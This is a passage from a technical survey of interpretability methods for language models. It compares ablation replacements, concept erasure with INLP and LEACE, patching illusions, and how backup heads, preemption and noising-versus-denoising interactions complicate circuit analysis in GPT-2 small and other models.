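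### Keeping only a circuit

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the researcher does the opposite and replaces everything outside the circuit. The choice of replacement matters much more here because the replaced components make up most of the model.

Suppose a circuit adds 5 to the score of "Mary", and 50 other components each add 0.2 to the score of whichever name is correct in the prompt they process. The intact model gives "Mary" a score of 15. Zero-ablating the circuit leaves "Mary" with 10. Resampling the circuit from a prompt about "Alice" also leaves "Mary" with 10 and gives "Alice" 5, so "Mary" wins either way. Now suppose we keep the circuit and ablate the other 50 components. Under zero ablation, "Mary" wins with 5 because no other name gets any score. Resampling all 50 from the prompt about "Alice" gives "Alice" 10, and "Mary" loses with 5. The circuit looks sufficient under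 zero ablation and insufficient under resample ablation, although it adds 5 to "Mary" in both cases. Mean ablation over prompts with many different names would give a result close to that of zero ablation, since the score from the 50 components would be spread across those names.

Zero ablation tests whether the circuit can produce the answer when the other components contribute nothing, while resampling tests whether it can outweigh what those components contribute when they process another prompt. Neither result describes an ordinary run, in which the other components also support "Mary".

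In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and counted each neuron, and each single channel of an attention head, as a component. With everything else at the predicting position set to zero, eight components were enough to produce the same next token as the full model. Eight random components did not produce it in any of 115 predictions. In twelve models that other people had trained, with up to 7 billion parameters, between two and sixteen components were enough.

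Thirteen components had to be removed before the prediction changed, whereas eight were enough to produce it when everything else was zeroed. One reason may be that zeroing everything else also removes the contributions that push against the predicted token. In Oskin's own model, these add up to about twenty times the net contribution in the token's favour, so the same eight components may not be enough when the opposing contributions are present. Oskin regards most of the opposing contributions as a by-product of how the model organises its residual stream, not as support for a different answer. Even so, his result shows that a few components can produce the token when the others are zeroed at that position, though the intact model still processes the text at earlier positions.

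Li and Janson compared the other replacements on circuits made of connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. For each replacement, they searched for a small circuit that gave a low loss when they replaced everything outside it. They compared the result with random circuits of 400 to 500 connections for IOI and 200 to 300 for the greater-than task.

| Replacement outside the circuit | IOI, searched | IOI, random | Greater-than, searched | Greater-than, random |
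|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 1.779 | 6.527 | 0.056 | 2.109 |
| Mean | 0.264 | 4.529 | 0.033 | 1.010 |
| Counterfactual | 0.191 | 4.264 | 0.021 | 1.785 |
| Optimal | 0.176 | 2.723 | 0.029 | 0.900 |

Each row uses a circuit found by a separate search, so the rows show how well a small circuit can perform under each replacement, not how the same components perform under different ones. Under resampling, the loss on IOI was nearly seven times as high as under mean ablation, but on the greater-than task it was less than twice as high. Li and Janson attribute the difference to the prompts. All the greater-than prompts share one template, so a resampled value nearly always comes from the same kind of word as the one it replaces. The IOI prompts use several templates, so resampling may replace a value at a verb with one computed at a name. Much of the apparent failure of IOI circuits under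 resampling therefore comes from misaligned words.

The searched circuits outperformed the random ones by more than 20 standard deviations under every ablation method tested, so this result does not depend on the method. The random circuits also provide evidence against the concern that optimal ablation's fitted constants might enable an unrelated set of components to do the task. The random circuits' IOI loss fell from 4.529 under mean ablation to 2.723 with fitted constants, but this is still about fifteen times the loss of the searched circuit. The test does not address the concern about backup heads, which can already do the task.

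The choice of ablation method did reverse the verdict on the IOI circuit that researchers had mapped by hand. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, that circuit looks poor, because the search found circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84% to 85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older methods overstate the damage, since the people who mapped the circuit understood the model's mechanism well. Their argument is partly circular, because it relies on the circuit being good to evaluate the methods used to test it. Wang and colleagues had already searched for gaps in their own circuit and found that it leaves out mechanisms that matter. Li and Subramani also cite Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), who found more generally that standard scores for circuits can be fragile.

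### When the choice changes a verdict

Li and Janson's proof can help settle some disagreements between methods. If one total ablation of a component causes a large loss and another causes almost none, the model can do without the component's information on those texts, because the second ablation removed all of it. The larger loss then reflects the effect of the replacement. If the loss stays large even with the best constant, the model depends on the component whichever total ablation a researcher uses. This reasoning requires a loss that can't be negative, such as KL divergence. With an average change in logit difference, gains on some texts can offset losses on others, as with the head that writes 3 + s.

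The choice of ablation method is most likely to change the conclusion about whether a component matters when the component's output is large but nearly constant, because zero ablation makes such a component look important and mean ablation does not. The conclusion can also change when later components respond to the size of a value but not its sign, or when the researcher resamples from texts with a different layout. It is less likely to change when the component's effect is large compared with the damage a replacement value can do, or when the claim is only that a circuit matters more than a random set of the same size.

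However, no choice of replacement activation corrects for compensation by other components. In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated, whether by mean or zero ablation. A small drop in performance under either method therefore shows that the model depends little on the name movers, but it may still use them heavily when they are intact.

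## Removing information instead of components

Ablating a head removes everything the head writes but leaves what other components have written about the same thing. Concept erasure removes a single property, such as part of speech, from a representation and leaves the rest alone. (The term is unrelated to the erasure in which a later component cancels what an earlier one wrote.) If three heads have all written a word's part of speech into the residual stream, concept erasure removes all three copies at once, which gets around one kind of redundancy. But the property may survive in a form that the method doesn't detect, and later layers may compute it again.

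### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues removed properties from BERT with an algorithm called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representations.
2. Project every representation onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. The probe can then no longer tell the representations apart.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common value.

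They then had the model predict words from the altered representations. Any large change could make the predictions worse, so they compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. They also gave the model the correct label for the property, as a short extra vector, and retrained the word-prediction layer to use it. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage.

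The figures below are for removals just before the word-prediction step, where the intact model predicts about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without random directions | Accuracy with the label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
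| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |

The evidence is much better for part of speech than for grammatical relations. Removing 738 random dimensions from BERT's 768-dimensional representations did nearly as much damage as removing the grammatical relations. Both removals left the model nearly useless, so the five-point gap between them is weak evidence for Elazar and colleagues' claim that grammatical relations matter for word prediction. Giving the grammatical-relation labels back did not fully restore accuracy, so INLP must have removed other information too.

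The damage also depended on the type of word. In a version of the test that hid the word from BERT, removing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. There are few determiners but thousands of nouns, so knowing the part of speech narrows the candidates much more when the hidden word is a determiner.

### What LEACE guarantees

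INLP removes so many directions because it finds them one probe at a time. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, that removing far fewer is enough. For any convex loss, such as the standard loss for training classifiers, the best linear predictor does no better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the property.

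Half of the proof is short. With a convex loss, the average loss over all nouns is at least the loss of the average prediction for nouns. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction for the average noun representation. The same holds for every other class, so if nouns, verbs and all other classes have the same average representation, the predictor can do no better than making that one prediction every time.

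LEACE therefore only has to make the averages equal. It replaces each representation x with

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Here W rescales the representations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that covaries with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula sets that part to its average, much as mean ablation does to a whole component. Of all the linear edits that give the guarantee, this one changes the representations least in mean squared distance.

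When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360, but after INLP a probe could still do better than guessing the most common tag. The methods also gave different results for where part of speech matters. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP, whereas with LEACE it was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues think the INLP result is hard to attribute to part of speech because INLP removed so much else. The original experiment supports them, because Elazar and colleagues also found the largest effect at layer 11 when BERT could see the words, after subtracting the damage caused by removing random directions.

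### Why the guarantee covers only linear readers

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, a and b, with nouns at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and other words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four points are equally common, the nouns and the other words both average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the outputs of two neurons that compute max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b) add up to 2 for every noun and 0 for every other word. A single MLP layer can compute this sum, so a transformer can still use the property when the averages are equal.

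The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts it with a stricter requirement that the property be unreadable within each group of examples that share a task label. In the example, the value of a is enough to identify the nouns among the words with b = 1.

A linear score can still carry information after the two classes' averages are equal, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out for scores that rank examples. If every verb scores 0, while two thirds of nouns score 1 and the rest score −2, both averages are 0, but a noun outranks a verb two times out of three. A neuron that responds only to scores above 0.5 would respond to two thirds of the nouns and none of the verbs.

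An experiment on short biographies suggests that this matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations and measured how much better a classifier recognised a profession for one gender than for the other. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the altered representations. The gap compares men and women within each profession, and LEACE doesn't guarantee that their average representations are equal there.

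Removing nonlinear information is much harder. Belrose and colleagues report that methods designed to block one kind of nonlinear predictor don't generalise well to others. They conjecture that no method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data was generated.

### How the information comes back

A property can survive removal in ways other than nonlinear encoding. It may remain at other token positions, and attention can copy it back from there. Elazar and colleagues, for example, did not edit the special tokens that BERT adds to each text. If a researcher edits only what one layer reads, the residual stream carries the unedited information past that layer to the next. Later layers may also recompute the property from related information, such as the word's identity.

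To measure recovery, Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the word was not masked, removing the property from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points. Removing it from a layer in the second half of the network lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

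When the word was hidden, information was hard to recover mainly if it had been removed from the lower layers. After a removal from the second layer, probes on later layers scored between 33% and 42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. Elazar and colleagues leave the cause open. One possibility is that later layers can use a visible word's identity, such as "dog", to recover the fact that it is a noun, and that hiding the word removes this clue.

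If removing part-of-speech information at an early layer does little harm, the model may still have been using it there, because later layers may have restored it. The probes don't settle this, because they only detect whether the information is present.

To prevent recovery, Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. Editing one layer changes what the next one receives, so they fitted each edit on the output of the layers they had already edited. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older removal method that doesn't adjust for correlations between dimensions.

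| Information removed | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-30B | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech, LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech, SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Baseline that knows only word frequencies | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues call this strong evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech. The difference from random directions supports this claim, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. After LEACE, Pythia-12B predicted worse than a baseline that ignores the context. Losing information can't explain that by itself, because a model with no information about the context could still predict from word frequencies. Some of the damage must come from later layers responding badly to the altered input, which Li and Janson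 call spoofing. SAL did even more damage, and Belrose and colleagues say it would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech.

### Recovering from a damaged input

Language models can also recover when the damage is in the text they receive. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small attention-only transformers, with 4 and 10 layers, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. All the training sequences were intact, but in the tests they replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers, never the last one, and counted a case as repaired if the model still gave the right next number. They also tested five instruction-tuned language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or with added irrelevant sentences.

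To find where the damage mattered, Garg and Beck ran a model on the damaged input and replaced some of its activations with those from the intact input. At the first layer of the 10-layer model, replacing the activations at a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as doing so at an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged positions mattered more, and by the late layers nearly all the effect was at the last position. The large models showed a similar shift, at depths that varied with the task. These figures are absolute changes, so they show where the activations matter but not whether a replacement raised or lowered the logit.

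They also tested whether particular heads do the repair in the 10-layer model. They ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time by making them attend equally to every position up to the current one. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the choice of layer, when zeros replaced some of the numbers.

| Numbers replaced | No heads ablated | 4 heads | 6 heads | 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
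| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Garg and Beck conclude that repair draws on what accumulates in the residual stream rather than on any one specialised head. The result is evidence against a single indispensable layer, but it doesn't rule out redundancy between heads in different layers. The ablated heads also still write an average of what they read from earlier positions, and that average may be useful in a regular sequence.

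Garg and Beck treat repairing a damaged input and compensating for an ablated component as related but distinct problems. When the input is damaged, every component still works, and the rest of the text often contains the missing information. A few intact numbers are enough to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, and in the language tasks Garg and Beck protected the answer choices and the passage's answer from damage. When a component is ablated, the text is intact but part of the computation is missing, and only later components can compensate. A model may therefore recover well from missing words but badly from an ablated head, or the reverse.

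"Repair" may also be too strong a word for some of these cases, because in many successful runs the 10-layer model may have had little to repair at the last position. When the model answered correctly, its representation at that position stayed close to the undamaged version throughout, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. When it failed, the similarity had fallen to about 0.40 by the last layer.

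The 10-layer model's accuracy originally fell to 50% when it lost 40% of the numbers. After further training on sequences with half of the numbers replaced, it could lose 90% before its accuracy fell that far. The further training hardly changed its accuracy on intact sequences.

### A patch that opens an unused route

All these forms of recovery can make a property look less important than it is. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe the opposite error in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They patch information instead of removing it, replacing the part of an activation that lies along one direction with the corresponding part from another input. If the answer changes to match, a researcher may conclude that the model uses that direction to carry the information. Makelov et al. argue that the patch may instead have created a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

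Their example is a network with one input, x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. The third carries the signal.

Now take x = 1, so that h = (1, 0, 1), and patch in values from a run with x = 5, where h = (5, 0, 5). We patch only along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the diagonal between the first two units. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0).

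| Patch from x = 5 into x = 1 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the diagonal has the same effect as patching the unit that carries the signal, even though replacing both units it involves has no effect. The first unit's value differs between the inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the second unit, which passes it to the output. Unlike a backup head, the second unit changes only because the researcher writes to it.

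Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts. To find a direction that carries the position signal to the name movers, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching it changes the answer as intended. Patching the direction they found in the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the circuit, reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%.

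As a test, they split the direction into a part that the layer's output weights ignore and a remainder, and patched only the remainder. The reduction shrank to 13.5%, so most of the effect depended on the ignored part. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with a reduction of 140.7% before the split and 127.5% after it. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

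### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which clearly carries the signal. The part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this vector, with the same inputs as above, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The genuine direction loses 80% of its effect, so the test would reject it.

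That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the subspace that the vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length 1, and this makes the output 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. Their objection still partly holds, because the diagonal also gives 5 under the rescaled test. This network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same remainder, and the test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the suspect one. The MLP layer in GPT-2 small outputs 768 numbers, so the test can distinguish directions there.

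They also object that the choice of units is arbitrary. When x = 1, the hidden vector (1, 0, 1) is the sum of (½, ½, 0), which lies along the diagonal, and (½, −½, 1). The first vector produces an output of 1, and the second produces −1 + 1 = 0. In this description, the diagonal supplies the whole output even without a patch. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but reply that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of the MLP layer with those of the residual stream, which are different parts of the model. This is a good reply if the question is whether the MLP layer carries the signal, because a researcher asking that has already chosen how to divide the model.

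Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a null result. They point out that a 50% reduction in the logit difference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the intact model's average logit difference is about 3.5 here, so a reduction of nearly half is substantial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three effects of this size together would change the answer.

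In their own search, Wu and colleagues also found hardly any of the position signal in the MLP layer. Patching the best direction in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the intended answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the MLP activations. The two groups therefore largely agree on where the signal is but disagree on how to interpret a partly successful patch elsewhere.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of another experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only insert one particular answer, and that researchers should test it on facts not used to fit it.

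## Formal analysis: what a single ablation cannot tell apart

Suppose two attention heads, a and b, can each supply the answer to a prompt. In one system, both heads write the answer, and the output is max(a, b). In the other, b writes only when a is absent. Head b has the value b available but writes b(1 − a), so the output is a + b(1 − a). Let a = b = 1.

| Heads removed | Output, first system | Output, second system | b writes, first system | b writes, second system |
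|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither single nor joint knockouts distinguish the two systems, because their formulas agree for every combination of zeros and ones. Yet b is active in the first intact run and inactive in the second. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), which represents causal stories as diagrams of simple neurons, makes the general point that equivalent functions can have different causes.

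### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers call the first arrangement overdetermination and the second preemption. Two rocks that hit a bottle at the same time overdetermine its breaking. In the usual example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, but Suzy's breaks it before Billy's gets there. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, because the main component, while it is active, cancels the other component's effect.

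"Used" means something different in each system. In the first, both heads write the answer, so crediting only one would be arbitrary, even though the model could do without either one alone. In the second, a produces the answer and b plays no part in this run, so saying that the model uses b describes what it would do under other conditions.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a more exact test of what caused a particular outcome. The investigator changes the supposed cause while holding any chosen set of other variables at their actual values. The supposed cause counts as a cause if the outcome then does not occur and no smaller part of the change would have prevented it. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle whole, so her throw was a cause.

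To apply the test to the second system, the investigator freezes b's output at 0 and removes a. The system's output falls to 0, so a is a cause. Removing b changes nothing, no matter what the investigator freezes, so b is not a cause. Freezing b while removing a is the same operation as measuring a's direct effect, so in cases of preemption Halpern's definition gives researchers a principled reason to prefer direct effects to ordinary ablation.

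It helps less with overdetermination. In the first system, freezing b at its actual value of 1 keeps the output at 1 when a is removed, so a is not a cause by itself. Removing both heads changes the output, so the pair is a cause and each head is what Halpern calls part of a cause. Earlier versions of the definition, which he developed with Judea Pearl, also let the investigator set b to a value it did not have. If b is set to 0, the output depends on a, so a counts as a cause by itself. Whether the model "uses" an overdetermined head therefore depends partly on the definition. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) also finds an anomaly in how the Halpern-Pearl theory distinguishes preemption from overdetermination.

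Direct effects distinguish the two systems, since a has a direct effect of 1 in the second and 0 in the first. But a head that does nothing also has a direct effect of 0, so overdetermined heads are hard to find. Mueller expects preemption to be easier to find, because a researcher can ablate the components already discovered and see what becomes active. Removing a from the second system leaves the output at 1, so simple ablation doesn't reveal it. Mueller's claim that simple ablation would discover the preempting component therefore holds only if the backup doesn't fully make up for the loss.

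Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. He still argues that missing even a few components matters, because some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others. The missed components would then not be a random sample, and the resulting account of the model would be biased.

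The second problem Mueller raises is that dependence is not transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, head A in a model may strongly affect head B, and B may strongly affect the output, even though ablating A does not change the output. Mueller therefore recommends reading each connection in a circuit as a claim about that connection alone, unless everything from A has to pass through B.

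### Noising and denoising

Ablation removes a component's value from a run that gives the right answer. A researcher can also do the reverse and restore the value in a run that doesn't give the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising, when the replacement comes from an altered prompt, and the second denoising. Noising tests whether the model needs the component's value to maintain its behaviour, while denoising tests whether that value is enough to restore it.

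They explain the difference with logic gates. If a later component C is active only when both A and B are (an AND gate), noising either one turns C off, but denoising only one doesn't restore C because the other is still missing. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), noising only one leaves C on, and denoising either one restores it.

Their made-up AND gate is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words raises the score of "Prize". The altered prompts are random words. Noising shows that the two words, the head and the neuron all matter. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because the model computed its inserted value from both words in the original run. A denoising experiment can therefore show that a component is sufficient given everything that went into its inserted value, but not that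 earlier components were unnecessary.

Denoising can also distinguish the two systems that knockouts can't. On an altered prompt where neither head has the answer, inserting either head's value from the original run restores the output to 1 in the first system. In the second, only a's value restores it, because b wrote 0 in the original run. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. The analogy fits the knockout table, but a purely preempted backup would fail the denoising test for an OR gate. Denoising would detect such a backup only if its value came from a run in which the main head was already ablated.

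Mueller suggests injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones. This would also reveal b, but it would show only that this head can produce the answer. The dispute over patched directions showed that writing a value into a dormant part of a model can have effects that never occur in an ordinary run.

### OR gates in GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such gates in an actual model in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They studied connections between components and added a third type of gate, the ADDER, in which the contributions sum. Noising should find every connection in AND and ADDER gates, and denoising every connection in OR and ADDER gates. They therefore ran both and classified the connections that only noising found as AND, those that only denoising found as OR, and those that both found as ADDER.

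How many branches of an OR gate noising finds depends on the search method. ACDC tests connections one at a time and drops each one whose removal has little effect. It drops the first branch of an OR gate that it tests, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it, so the search order determines which branch ends up in the circuit. Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over all connections at once, also keeps one branch, and which one depends on the mask's starting values. EAP finds neither branch because it uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect with all the others intact. Chen and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a one-layer transformer built for the purpose, with two heads that each write 1. If x is the sum of what the heads write, ReLU(x − 1), the larger of x − 1 and 0, gives an AND gate, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives an OR gate.

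One branch of every OR gate is enough for faithfulness but not for completeness. Chen and colleagues tested completeness differently from Wang and colleagues, by removing the circuit from the model and measuring the damage. A circuit that contains only one branch of an OR gate fails this test because the other branch stays in the model and still supplies the answer. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on IOI, the greater-than task and a task with pronouns such as "themselves". Removing the circuits found by noising and denoising together reduced GPT-2 small's performance more than removing those found by noising alone. The gap was largest for EAP, as the theory predicts.

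The combined circuits were also more stable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, pairs found by noising alone differed by more connections than pairs found by both methods: about 22 more under ACDC, 90 more under Edge Pruning and 5 more under EAP. But faithfulness hardly improved, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to show that the combined circuits are better.

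The best evidence that the gates are real comes from removing two connections into the same component. Removing one connection labelled OR had little effect. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a component also came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as when several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head. But the labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. If the denoising search keeps more, some ADDER connections appear only in its list and are mislabelled OR. Chen and colleagues therefore make the two lists equally long, which assumes that AND and OR connections are equally common.

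None of the three gates has an input that turns another off, so none of them describes a preempted backup. Chen and colleagues classify the three name movers as inputs to an ADDER gate at the output. If that is right, their contributions add up, and removing them has a small effect because of how other components respond, not because of an OR gate at the output.

When several routes are interchangeable, repeated searches can return different circuits for the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, varying only how rare the copied tokens were. The circuits differed between rarity levels, and also between repeated searches at the same level. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million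 parameters, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests did detect different mechanisms. A component's absence from one extracted circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compare this to what Edelman and Gally (2001) called degeneracy in biology, where different structures can do the same job. Biologists who damage part of a brain or disable a gene face the same inference problem. If the animal behaves normally, another structure may have been doing the job all along or may have taken over after the loss. The biological case is harder because an animal can recover for weeks after a lesion, and one that lacks a gene from conception develops without it, which is closer to pruning a model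 while training continues than to ablating it with its weights fixed.

### The interaction inside an ablation

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component because its effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing, which statisticians call an interaction. In one study of a stomach infection, alcohol appeared to raise the risk in younger people and lower it in older ones, so no single figure describes its effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues cite this example in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and work out how interactions affect measurements on transformers.

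Let x be the original prompt and x′ the altered one, and let M and M′ be the component's values on them. Four runs are needed:

- Y(x), the original prompt with nothing changed
- Y(x, M′), the original prompt with the component's altered value (noising)
- Y(x′, M), the altered prompt with the component's original value (denoising)
- Y(x′), the altered prompt with nothing changed

Then

noising effect = Y(x) − Y(x, M′),

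pure indirect effect = Y(x′, M) − Y(x′),

interaction = Y(x) − Y(x, M′) − Y(x′, M) + Y(x′).

The interaction is the first effect minus the second, so noising measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, while denoising measures only the pure indirect effect. With these signs, a helpful component has a positive effect. "Indirect" here means that the prompt affects the output through the component. The term therefore covers everything the component does, including what McGrath and colleagues call its direct effect.

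In the first system both heads write 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. For a, the four runs give Y(x) = 1, Y(x, M′) = max(0, 1) = 1, Y(x′, M) = max(1, 0) = 1 and Y(x′) = 0. The noising effect is 0, the pure indirect effect is 1, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The same calculation for the other arrangements gives:

| Arrangement | Head | Noising effect | Pure indirect effect | Interaction |
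|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination, max(a, b) | a or b | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Preemption, a + b(1 − a) | a | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Preemption, a + b(1 − a) | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND gate, min(a, b) | a or b | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sum, a + b | a or b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A head with a negative interaction may share a function with another active head, or it may suppress one. Neither method detects the preempted head, which has an interaction of 0, the same as a head with no connection to the task.

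The word "pure" can also mislead, since the pure indirect effect still depends on context. It leaves out the interaction because it is measured while the rest of the model processes a different prompt. Replacing noising with denoising is therefore not enough to show what a component does in an ordinary run.

### How large the interaction can be

The interaction depends on the output's curvature. Suppose the output is (m + r)², where m comes from the component and r from the rest of the model. On the altered prompt both are 0, and on the original m = 1 and r = 3. The interaction is 16 − 9 − 1 + 0 = 6. This equals the change in m (1) times the change in r (3) times the second derivative of the square (2). If the output were m + r, the second derivative and the interaction would both be 0.

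For a transformer, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_M^⊤ H̄ δ_B,

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature).

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it (the residual stream and the other heads in its layer). H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region spanned by the four runs. The largest curvature is the maximum size of the unaveraged matrix in that region. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the effects of the two changes are additive.

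The choice of altered prompt therefore determines much of the disagreement between noising and denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models by each measure and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement. These are the figures for GPT-2 small:

| Task | What changes in the altered prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
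| IOI | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names, none repeated | 0.509 |

The correlation can be lower in larger models. It fell to 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

The closest possible prompts are not always the best choice, because the two methods agree better on them partly because they test for fewer functions. When the two names in an IOI prompt are swapped, the altered prompt still repeats a name, so noising barely changes the output of a head that detects repetition. All four induction heads then fall outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the altered prompt repeats no name.

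Artificial benchmarks can also hide the problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that Tracr compiles from human-written code, because they know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, every interaction was practically zero. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so effects usually add up. A method may therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained one.

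### The heads of the IOI circuit

Noising and denoising failed on different parts of the circuit in a test on 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a prompt that used unrelated names. The effects below are in units of the logit difference.

| Head | Role | Noising effect | Pure indirect effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +0.29 | +2.58 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.47 | +1.09 | −1.56 |
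| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.38 | +0.82 | −0.44 |
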